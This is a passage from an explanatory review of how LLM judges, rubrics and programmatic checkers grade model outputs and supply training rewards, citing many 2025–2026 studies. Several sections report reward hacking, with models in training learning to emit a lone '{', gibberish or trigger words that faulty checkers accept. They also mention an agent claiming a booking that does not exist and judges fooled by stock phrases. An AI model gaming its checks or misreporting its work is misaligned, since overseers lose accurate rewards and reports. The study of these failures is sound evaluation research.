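Without a rubric, all three models passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports that left out one of the planted weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all of these incomplete reports, Haiku 5.5 passed 83 percent and Opus 5.5 passed 75 percent. They had not been told to check for completeness. With six hand-written rules for each system, Sonnet caught every flawed report and still passed 95.8 percent of the correct ones. With 12 rules written by Opus, Sonnet again caught every flawed report but passed only 4.2 percent of the correct ones.

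Switching the judge model changed these pass rates by only a few points. Nearly every report failed because Opus's rules required things the task had never called for, such as a recommendation to turn off anonymous access. A developer might mistakenly blame a harsh judge for those failures.

The hand-written rules had an advantage because their author knew each system's weaknesses. The researchers therefore repeated the test on RAGTruth, a public dataset in which people had marked whether answers were faithful to their source documents. This time, Opus wrote general rules for the whole dataset.

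| Rules | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Giving the judge three rules was arguably better than giving it none. Adding seven more caught few additional faults and led the judge to reject more than a third of the faithful answers. One of the seven banned any inference beyond what the source directly supported, and it led the judge to reject about half of the faithful answers to questions. Answers that draw on several passages nearly always require some inference, and the human annotators had accepted such inferences.

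### Splitting the wrong text

A judge can also miss a fault in an answer because of how it divides its task. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported. One version of the judge split the candidate into separate claims and checked each against the reference. Another version judged the candidate as a whole, without listing claims, using a short rubric that mentioned completeness.

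On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, the overall version was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate with all four models tested. A judge that checks only the claims in an answer can confirm every one without noticing that others are missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 percent of the incomplete answers this way. When Zhang had it split the reference instead and check whether the candidate covered each part, it recognised 87 percent. Its accuracy on the whole dataset rose to 93 percent, compared with 72 percent for the overall version.

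The first claim-splitting prompt didn't mention completeness, which favoured the overall version. Zhang tried other wordings on a smaller sample, including one that mentioned completeness. With Claude Opus 4.6, the overall prompts still scored 88 to 94 percent, against 78 percent for claim splitting.

The ranking reversed on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers repeat common misconceptions. Judging an answer claim by claim was at least as accurate as judging it as a whole with every model, and about three points more accurate with Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The errors in these answers are false claims, which a claim-by-claim check is designed to catch.

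Zhang made the labels mechanically. A complete answer was a copy of the reference, and an incomplete ASQA answer contained the first half of the listed answers. The judge that split the reference was therefore repeating almost exactly the operation that produced the labels. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand, to a looser standard of completeness, claim splitting did slightly better than the overall version with every model. One person's labels on 60 answers aren't enough to establish which method is better, but they do show how much the result depends on whether an omission counts as a fault. In the library's case, the rule "mention the date" will catch a missing date, while checking the truth of each sentence in a post never will.

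### How often a judge misapplies a clear rule

A wrong verdict in these results can come from a bad rule or from a judge that misapplies a good one. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) isolated the judge's errors. They collected 2,458 cases, each with one output, one rule and a human ruling on whether the output met the rule. The outputs were research reports and logs from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code and run commands over many steps. The researchers first removed rules that depended on taste or missing information, or that combined several conditions.

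The study scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of satisfied rules a judge marks as satisfied and the share of broken rules it marks as broken. A judge that marks every rule as satisfied scores 50. Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |
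| Best judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| People | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 88.1 | 71.6 |

When a rule is clear, the best models apply it about as well as people do. If anything, the comparison overstates how well people do, because the final labels came from settling disagreements between the same two groups of annotators. Small models fall much further behind on the long logs, where the evidence for a ruling may be spread over dozens of steps.

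Even a strong judge can misapply an explicit rule. In one example, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secrets and never to mention that rule to the user. When a user requested a secret key, the assistant refused and explained that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It ruled that the assistant had, because the key stayed secret. This was wrong, since the refusal itself disclosed the instruction. The judge had in effect ruled on whether the refusal was right, which is a more familiar question than the one in the rule.

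A rubric needs many rulings, so errors accumulate even when accuracy is near 95 percent. If each ruling is right 94.7 percent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that ten rulings are all right is about 58 percent. At 89.4 percent accuracy, it is about 33 percent. Voting over repeated rulings helps somewhat, with diminishing returns.

How a judge checks the work also matters. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 2,464 human rulings on agents' work in 24 investment-banking tasks, where a judge has to inspect the files an agent produced. They compared checkers by F1, which falls with both misses and false alarms and reaches 1 when there are none. Their checker, Gandalf, scored 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash, against 0.852 for the best existing checker, at a fifth of the cost. With GPT-5.4 models, its lead exceeded 0.12,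 which is larger than many of the gaps between judge models.

### Rules that readers interpret differently

Peng and colleagues could throw out vague rules, but the people who apply a real policy can't. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose measuring a rule's ambiguity by how much readers disagree when they apply it. Each reader says whether the rule permits a particular case. If x is the average judgment, with 1 for "permits" and 0 for "doesn't", the disagreement on that case is

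4x(1 − x)

This score is 0 when readers are unanimous, 0.84 when they split 70–30, and 1 when they split evenly. The rule's ambiguity is the average score over many cases.

A rule can sound firm and still be ambiguous in use. The classroom rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" plainly covers a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, but readers may be unsure whether it covers one who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. Dong and colleagues wrote rules that sounded decisive but divided readers. LLMs that rated the text directly failed to identify these rules as ambiguous, but simulating readers and counting their disagreements worked.

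Company policies for chatbots contain many such rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 5,000 chatbot responses against OpenAI's model spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Each judge received the whole document and ruled each response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Pairs of judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42.

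In one disputed case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but would still prepare the children for college. The chatbot supplied a detailed outline without either topic. o3 ruled that this complied with the spec because the outline contained no scientific falsehoods and the chatbot had gently mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. Claude 4 Sonnet ruled that it didn't comply because the spec requires factual accuracy and the response deliberately omitted two well-established theories. Both judges interpreted the request and the response correctly, but they disagreed about whether a true but selective account counts as accurate, which the spec leaves unclear.

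Claude wasn't always stricter than o3. In a case about how banks assess loan applications, it accepted a response that o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Disagreements like this are hard to remove by adjusting a judge's overall strictness.

The researchers designed the requests to set values against each other, so the kappa of 0.42 can't be used to infer how well judges would agree on ordinary conversations. But it shows that judges can disagree substantially on hard cases even when they have a long written standard.

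In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) at Cisco tried to leave less room for interpretation by writing a long definition for each of three kinds of harmful content. Each definition includes required elements, exclusions, decision steps and worked examples, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Three models and three human annotators applied the same definitions to 392 test conversations.

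| Category | Human annotators not unanimous | Models not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The difference is large for non-violent crime but amounts to about two conversations for harassment. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when they should have judged each category separately. People also find it hard to keep hundreds of lines of exceptions in mind, whereas a model can reread the whole document for every conversation.

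The researchers also compared the long definitions with one-paragraph versions on real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with the short definition and 0.4 with the long one. This 57-fold reduction, cited in the abstract, probably overstates the gain in shared understanding. The long definitions contain many exclusions, so models flag fewer conversations and agree more often by chance, which kappa would correct for.

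Even the long text left some cases open. In a sample of the remaining disagreements between the strongest models, most cases were ambiguous, and each model cited a different but real provision of the document. For example, slurs in educational material fell under both a rule about slurs and an exclusion for education.

### Agreement with whom?

Berlin and Swanda's models agreed on what a document meant, but that doesn't show that users would accept the standard in it.

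Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, had three judges from different companies rank 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. They first used an existing method in which the judge reads a checklist but returns a single score from 1 to 10. The two judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 models the same rank. Gemini 3 Flash put Gemini 3 Pro first, while the other two judges preferred GPT-5.2. When the judges instead answered yes or no for each item, 14 models held the same rank, and all 16 did after the researchers removed about a third of the rules.

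Since both methods involve a list of criteria, the benefit seems to come mainly from asking for separate rulings. This benefit is smaller than the counts suggest, because the overall rankings were already nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.986. The last step is also partly circular, because the researchers used rulings on the same 16 models to decide which rules to discard. One of their filters removed rules that the two best-scoring models failed and the worst one passed. Most importantly, the results show agreement among judges, and all three judges could apply a set of rules alike and still rank the models in an order that Brazilian users would dispute.

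Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this gap with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance. They took the view that judges disagree where a rubric is unclear. They split each rubric into clauses, had five judges from three companies apply them to practice items, and identified the clauses that caused the most disagreement. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses using the disputed items and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses chosen at random.

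On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, the measure used earlier for repeated verdicts. Rewriting random clauses had little effect, so the choice of clauses mattered. Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 on Kendall's tau, with a margin of −0.037 to 0.021. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement showed a gain that met the researchers' criteria.

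This makes sense because an unclear clause has several possible readings, and the editor's rewrite picks one. All five judges can then follow that reading, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it is the one the experts had in mind. A developer who tracks only disagreement among the judges would see it fall, but could not tell whether the verdicts had moved closer to the experts'.

### Who should write the rules?

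*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of having a model write the rules for a judge. The rules were tested on JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers.

| Rules the judge used | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
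| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| As above, then split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3% | 64.8% |

Rules written from the question alone lowered GPT-4o's score by nearly 13 points, and with these rules both judges did worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Ties may be part of the reason, because the judge prefers an answer only if its rule score is strictly higher, and general rules such as "explains the reasoning clearly" will often give two competent answers the same score.

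The full method starts with eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight satisfy a rule, a model breaks it into narrower rules, on the theory that a rule most answers meet can't be used to distinguish between those answers. Two filters then remove duplicate rules and rules that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The average number of rules grows from about 7 to about 20.

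Shen and colleagues justify these steps by treating each rule as a vote on which answer is better. A rule's edge, μ, is how far its votes lean towards the right answer on average. Let w be the weights and Σ the table of variances and correlations in the rules' errors. In simplified form, the chance of a wrong verdict is then at most

exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

so a larger fraction means a lower limit on error. For m rules with equal weights, the same edge μ, the same error variance σ² and a correlation ρ between any two rules' errors, the fraction becomes

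mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ))

If the rules' errors are independent, ten rules make the fraction ten times as large as one rule does. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, ten rules make it only 1.8 times as large, and adding more rules can never more than double it. Five phrasings of the same complaint therefore improve reliability little more than one does, and much the same is true of repeated votes from the same judge. A rule that tends to favour the worse answer has a negative edge and makes the verdict less reliable.

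Some of the improvement on JudgeBench may come from rules that hint at the correct solution. The rules were written with sample answers in view, and half of those answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. This is less of a concern on the second dataset, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4o's accuracy there was 67.1 percent without rules, 55.2 percent with rules written from the question alone, and 73.7 percent with the full method.

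Rules written by people can work much better still. *RubricBench* (2026) compares judges with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with one written by people.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |

GPT-4o-mini with a human rubric was far more accurate than GPT-5.1 with a rubric it wrote itself. The difference was greatest on safety questions, where human rubrics spelled out when a model should refuse. On those questions, judges scored about 25 to 30 percent with model-written rubrics and over 90 percent with human ones. As with the essay tutors, human rubrics have an advantage if their writers share the standard used to decide the correct answers. Even with human rubrics, accuracy levelled off at around 85 percent.

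It takes less work for a person to write the rubric and a model to review it for gaps and unclear wording. Asgari and colleagues tried this with the hand-written rules from their security test. Under the original rules, 97.2 percent of correct reports passed. After Claude Opus 5.5 revised the rules over four rounds, without seeing which reports were correct, 5.6 percent passed in one run and 11.1 percent in another. Opus had mostly added requirements that reports recommend a fix, which the task didn't ask for.

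The original rules caught none of the reports that omitted a weakness their author hadn't anticipated, while the revised rules caught up to 91.7 percent of them. This gain means little, though, because the revised rules also failed nearly every good report, and a rubric that strict will fail most bad ones too.

The researchers repaired a different rubric, which Opus had drafted and which happened to pass the same 5.6 percent of correct reports. Three rounds of self-review left that figure unchanged. Having the model write its own test reports didn't help either. A judge agreed with the intended verdict on at least 71 of the 72 reports in every round, but the model had written its "good" reports to the same mistaken standard. Finally, the researchers showed Opus 36 reports marked pass or fail, along with the judge's rulings on them. After one revision, the rubric passed 80.6 to 83.3 percent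 of correct reports and still caught every fault it had caught before.

The prompt described the 36 labels as coming from security analysts, but the researchers knew the right verdicts because they had planted the flaws. The result is therefore little evidence of how well labels would work if they came from people who make mistakes or disagree. It also doesn't show that labels would have fixed the hand-written rubric after its four revisions.

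Further self-review reversed some of the improvement from labels. The labels had led Opus to add a rule that a report should mention every other real weakness in the system. When Opus later reviewed the rubric without labels, it called this rule vague and deleted it for nearly every system. The share of unexpected omissions caught then fell from 100 percent to 25 percent in one run and 8.3 percent in the other. Similarly, learning from the human labels in RAGTruth raised the share of faithful answers passed from 42.9 to 71.4 percent, but one round of self-review cut it to 46.4 percent.

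### When explicit rules help

Rules help a judge when they match the standard people would apply, and a developer can test for that only with outputs people have already judged. The test set needs plenty of good outputs to show whether the rules are too strict. Opus's draft rubric rejected almost every report, so it would score 89 percent accuracy on a set in which 90 percent of the reports were flawed, but 52 percent on a set with equal numbers of good and flawed reports.

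Combining the rulings needs as much care as writing the rules. When Asgari and colleagues let a report pass with one broken rule, the draft's pass rate for correct reports rose from 5.6 to 69.4 percent with no change to its wording. But a faulty report also passes if it breaks only one rule. Allowing one broken rule is reasonable when the rules overlap, but dangerous when each guards against a different serious fault.

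Judges also do better with separate questions and relevant examples. To grade student essays, Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra context and three scored essays on the same topic, and had it rate each quality in a separate call. Its agreement with people on word choice, for example, was 0.554, up from 0.439 when it rated all the qualities at once. Adding examples made almost no difference on the instruction-following task, where they came from other instructions. Separate calls cost more, and Peng and colleagues found the same tradeoff between accuracy and cost when judges checked several rules together.

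Careless editing can also make a working rubric worse. Asgari and colleagues suggest a simple way to measure what each rule contributes when an output has to satisfy all of them. If a report breaks three rules, each gets a third of the credit for failing it. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. If the rules are added in random order, the first broken one fails the report, and each of the three is equally likely to come first. Rules that get credit only for failing good reports should be removed because they cause false alarms, while any rule that is the only one to catch some flawed report should be kept. Of the 186 rules that models deleted when reviewing their own security rubrics, 78 had each been the only rule to catch some flawed report, and only 2 had caused any false alarms.

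Some standards are hard to split into separate rules. When Asgari and colleagues gave a judge the ten RAGTruth rules as a single paragraph and had it return one verdict, it passed 75 percent of the faithful answers. It passed 41 percent when answers had to meet every rule separately, because one borderline inference could fail an otherwise faithful answer. Combining the rules made almost no difference for the hand-written security rules, which stated firm requirements. The library's hashtag ban is also a firm requirement, so it suits a separate verdict. "Friendly" and "lively" are matters of degree, so a judge may handle them better by reading both descriptions and giving one verdict on the post.

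## When is a program a better checker than a model?

A hashtag ban seems well suited to a program because the check fits on one line, takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Anthropic's guidance for developers ranks code first among grading methods, as the fastest and most reliable. But the library's check, which searches for a "#" followed by a letter, would flag a web link containing "#events" and miss "#2026BookSale", and it would repeat both mistakes on every run.

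### What code can test

A program can test any rule that a developer can define precisely in terms of the text or its effects. Such rules can cover length, format, final maths answers and whether code works. Unit tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

Code can also check whether an AI agent followed a policy when the agent's actions leave a record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a support agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and resolved the ticket. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. The code checks the records because an agent can claim to have done something it hasn't, such as booking a flight when the database contains no reservation.

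Code can't directly test empathy, clarity or whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. A developer can only code a stand-in, such as a list of friendly words, and a rude post could contain all of them. Even when a policy is firm, the coded version can miss its intent. A limit of 100 on each refund would allow two refunds of 60 for the same complaint. A coded check can also fail a good result. In a test about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for, so the test marked it as a failure.

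### The same mistake every time

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often maths checkers reject correct answers. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore an error, so nobody has to judge the cases by hand. She scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle.

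| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Text comparison from DeepSeek's maths project | 95.2% |
| Text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% |
| math-verify, default settings | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different results on about half of the rewrites. With the default settings, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of the failures. Adding a full stop to a correct answer could be enough to make it fail. Some kinds of rewrite are more common than others in real answers, so these percentages don't predict how many correct answers the software would reject in practice.

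The second checker in the table never rejected a correct rewrite, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7 percent of them. It also allows a relative error of 0.01 percent, so it wrongly accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. Xin gave it answers that were off by one. Whenever it returned a verdict, it rejected them if the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted them otherwise.

Unit tests can reject correct code as well as accept incorrect code. OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected working code, which amounts to at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*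 that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

Tests also miss faults, because they try only some inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers used in training. In one of these studies, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Gupta and Joshi conclude that which kind of error a checker tends to make depends on what it tests and who built it. Programs that compare final answers mostly raise false alarms, while LLM judges and human-written unit tests mostly miss faults, though there are exceptions in each group.

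### Programs and models as maths checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison of programs and models as checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets and collected two model answers per problem. They then used GPT-4o to label the 8,000 answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with the reference answers. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93).

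In one test, three widely used programs checked answers from a strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When a program accepted a maths answer, the answer was correct about 99 percent of the time or more. The programs' weakness was rejecting correct answers, particularly on another dataset of general science questions.

| Program | False alarms, maths | False alarms, general science |
|---|---|---|
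| Verl | 8 to 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5 to 14% | 42% |
| math-verify | 5 to 12% | 53% |

In one case, the program rejected a model's answer of 45° when the reference answer was π/4, which is the same angle. Programs also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve. A program that works well today may therefore reject more correct answers as the model it checks improves.

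Models were more accurate on these fixed test sets, but mainly when they had been trained to check answers. General-purpose models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters did about as well as math-verify at best, and one rejected more than a fifth of the correct answers. General-verifier, which was trained for checking, rejected only 2 to 4 percent of correct maths answers.

Huang and colleagues then combined the two kinds of checker. The program checks every answer first, and a model reviews only the answers the program rejects. This can reduce false alarms but not add any. It can, however, add misses, because the model may accept a wrong answer that the program had rejected. With a small general-purpose model as the reviewer, the false alarm rate fell by about 3 percentage points on average, but on the hardest dataset the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 98.8 to 95.4 percent.

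Next they used the checkers to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. The maths scores below are averages over six benchmarks, and the science score comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Training data | Before training | Program alone | Best hybrid | Hybrid with their own trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
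| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The best hybrid beat the program each time, and on DeepScaleR it added 25.7 percent to the training time. The last column shows the failure of a checker that Huang and colleagues trained themselves. On answers that the program had rejected, this checker was more accurate than the model they started from. But after about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the rewards it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model in training had learned to produce answers that the checker wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. The table understates the damage because it gives the best score from each run.

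Huang and colleagues then tested 13 kinds of trick on a range of models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted up to 78 percent of wrong answers with one of these tricks. Larger models resisted better on average, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 38 percent with the same trick. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted almost none in the main tests. That result may not hold elsewhere, since another study that Gupta and Joshi cite fooled the same model 67 percent of the time with single symbols and stock opening phrases. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Huang and colleagues' basic prompt told the judge to reject nonsensical answers.

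Their advice has three parts:

- Use a program alone where it rarely makes either kind of error.
- Where good rules are lacking, let a model review the program's rejections.
- For that review, prefer a model that gives its verdict directly over one that writes out its reasoning first.

The first two follow from the results. The third is based on a single family of checkers, xVerify, which resisted nearly every trick and remained reliable in a training run. This may be due to its training data rather than the form of its verdicts.

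### How errors shrink the training signal

Gupta and Joshi use a simple model of what a checker's errors do to training. Suppose that a checker raises false alarms on 10 percent of correct answers and misses 20 percent of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.20. With a perfect checker the averages would be 1 and 0, so the gap that training relies on has shrunk from 1 to 0.70. In general, the gap is

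J = 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate

On one set of maths problems in the survey, a program had a false-alarm rate of 10.4 percent and no misses, which gives a J of 0.90. An LLM checker had a false-alarm rate of 16.2 percent and a miss rate of 33.6 percent, so its J was 0.50.

When J is 0, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so the reward gives no training signal. A checker that accepts every answer has a J of 0 because it raises no false alarms but misses every fault. When J is negative, wrong answers receive a higher average reward than correct ones.

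Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what follows for GRPO, the algorithm that compares each reward with the average for its group. Let p be the share of wrong answers the model gives to a problem. In their simplified model, p changes over time at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the size of each training step and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides whether the share of wrong answers, p, falls or rises. If J is above 0, p shrinks towards 0, and a smaller J only makes this slower. If J is 0, there is no systematic change, and if J is below 0, p grows towards 1. If the model never gets a problem right, p is already 1 and even a perfect checker can't help.

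Rad and colleagues saw the predicted switch at a J of 0 when they flipped rewards at random while training a model to write Python. But training stops after a limited number of steps, so a delay can still lower the final score, and two checkers with the same J can lower it by different amounts. With clean rewards, the model scored 20.8. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses.

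### Why systematic errors do more harm

The formula assumes that the checker's errors are random among correct answers and among incorrect ones. A model can't learn to cause random errors, but if a checker always accepts answers containing a certain word, the model can learn to use that word.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and otherwise reasoned much as before. Its accuracy stalled below the normal level because wrong answers also earned full reward. Another version accepted any answer containing "python", and the model began writing Python-like code and inventing the result. Its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker.

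The two words had such different effects because of what the model wrote after them. Ordinary working usually follows "Certainly", while "python" made the model less likely to do the sum. How often the model used each word before training also mattered, because a model can't be rewarded for using a word it never produces.

A checker's error rate at the start of training can be a poor guide to the outcome. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more harm, probably because it pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low. In another test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Its J was close to 0 at the start, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. J can change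 during training because the model changes which answers the checker sees.

Using a correct checker for one step in every ten was enough for runs that had stalled to mostly recover, but runs that had collapsed needed it every second step.

These errors were planted, and faults in real checkers may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on unit tests that were already incomplete. Wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common on average, and accuracy on separate problems hardly changed. But close to half of the reward that the weak tests let through went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable group of tasks. Most research of this kind also uses similar models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

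### Checking an agent's work

Program checks look particularly good when a task leaves records that code can compare. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested them on agents that had to call tools, gather figures and report a total. One check recalculated the total from the figures the agent had received, and another checked whether the agent had made every required call. Dubey compared these checks with a behavioural monitor, which is not an LLM judge but a statistical model that learns the pattern of successful runs and flags runs that depart from it.

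| Checker | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Behavioural monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, which gave them an advantage, so he tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. They caught 93 percent of the failures and again raised no false alarms on 64 successful runs. With agents built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on 10 successes. The repeat matters because a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5 percent could still produce zero false alarms in 63 runs.

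None of this shows that program checks beat LLM judges. Dubey tested a judge separately, on 161 other prompts. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55 percent of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It caught every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal but only 18 percent of those with corrupted data. Program checks also miss some errors. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible price and the agent adds it up correctly, the recalculated total will match the agent's.

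Dubey also used the checks in a repair loop. He returned 55 failed runs to the last point at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Retrying without feedback fixed 16 percent of them, since a model's output varies from run to run. Telling the agent which check had failed fixed 45 percent, though some of those runs would have succeeded without the feedback. With feedback, the success rate across all 120 runs rose from 52 to 73 percent. No correct run got worse, because the checks never sent one back for repair.

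### Testing the checker before training

A developer can look for bugs in a checker before a model finds them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, does this with fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs. Ray mostly generated wrong answers to find ones the checker would miss, whereas Xin used rewritten correct answers to find false alarms. He ran each answer through a deliberately buggy checker and a stricter one. Any answer that only the buggy checker accepts points to a fault the developer can fix.

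The buggy checkers missed 83 percent of the wrong maths answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs. Ray put the bugs there, so these figures are little evidence of how common such bugs are. The maths checker accepted the first number it found anywhere in the text. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut its misses from 83 to 23 percent. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the remaining misses. The tool-call checker improved most when it checked the values an agent supplied, not just whether the agent had filled in the required fields.

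A simple trial-and-error search quickly found these bugs. It kept whatever the buggy maths checker rewarded and reached an average reward of 0.97, but the stricter checker accepted only 15 percent of the same answers.

Ray also tested existing software. math-verify accepted all ten wrong answers that had the right number somewhere in the text but not as the marked final answer, while a stricter checker rejected them. Ray presents this as a trade-off, since a stricter checker can parse fewer formats. The warning is sensible, but his test doesn't show this downside, because the stricter checker still accepted all 40 correct answers. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Developers should therefore measure how often a checker returns a verdict as well as how often the verdict is right.

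### Dividing the work

The library can use a program to check its word limit. For the date rule, a program can look for "14 March" and "14/3", and a model can read only the posts that contain neither. Most posts then don't need a model to check the date, and a post that says "the fourteenth of March" still passes. A model should judge whether each post is friendly.

The model should review the kind of verdict that the program most often gets wrong. Maths programs are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so Huang and colleagues sent their model the rejections. Incomplete unit tests tend to pass faulty code, so a model would help more by reviewing code that has passed. Requiring both checkers to approve every output would let fewer wrong outputs through, but a correct output would be rejected if either checker made a mistake. A reviewing model used in training also needs testing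 against tricks such as the lone "{", since it can accept outputs that the program had correctly rejected.

Neither kind of checker can settle what an unclear rule means. Anthropic suggests that a task is ready for testing when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. One coding benchmark fell short of this because a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. Someone had to decide where the file should go and say so in the task. If the library's staff disagree about whether "this Saturday" counts as mentioning the date, they should settle that before anyone automates the check.

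## Does naming the broken rule help more than saying "wrong"?

Suppose the library has a checker that never makes a mistake. It rejects the post that ends with "#BookSale", and the model gets another try. The library can send back just "wrong", or it can explain the fault. An explanation can contain up to four parts.

| Part | Example for the library's post |
|---|---|
| Name of the rule | The post breaks the hashtag rule. |
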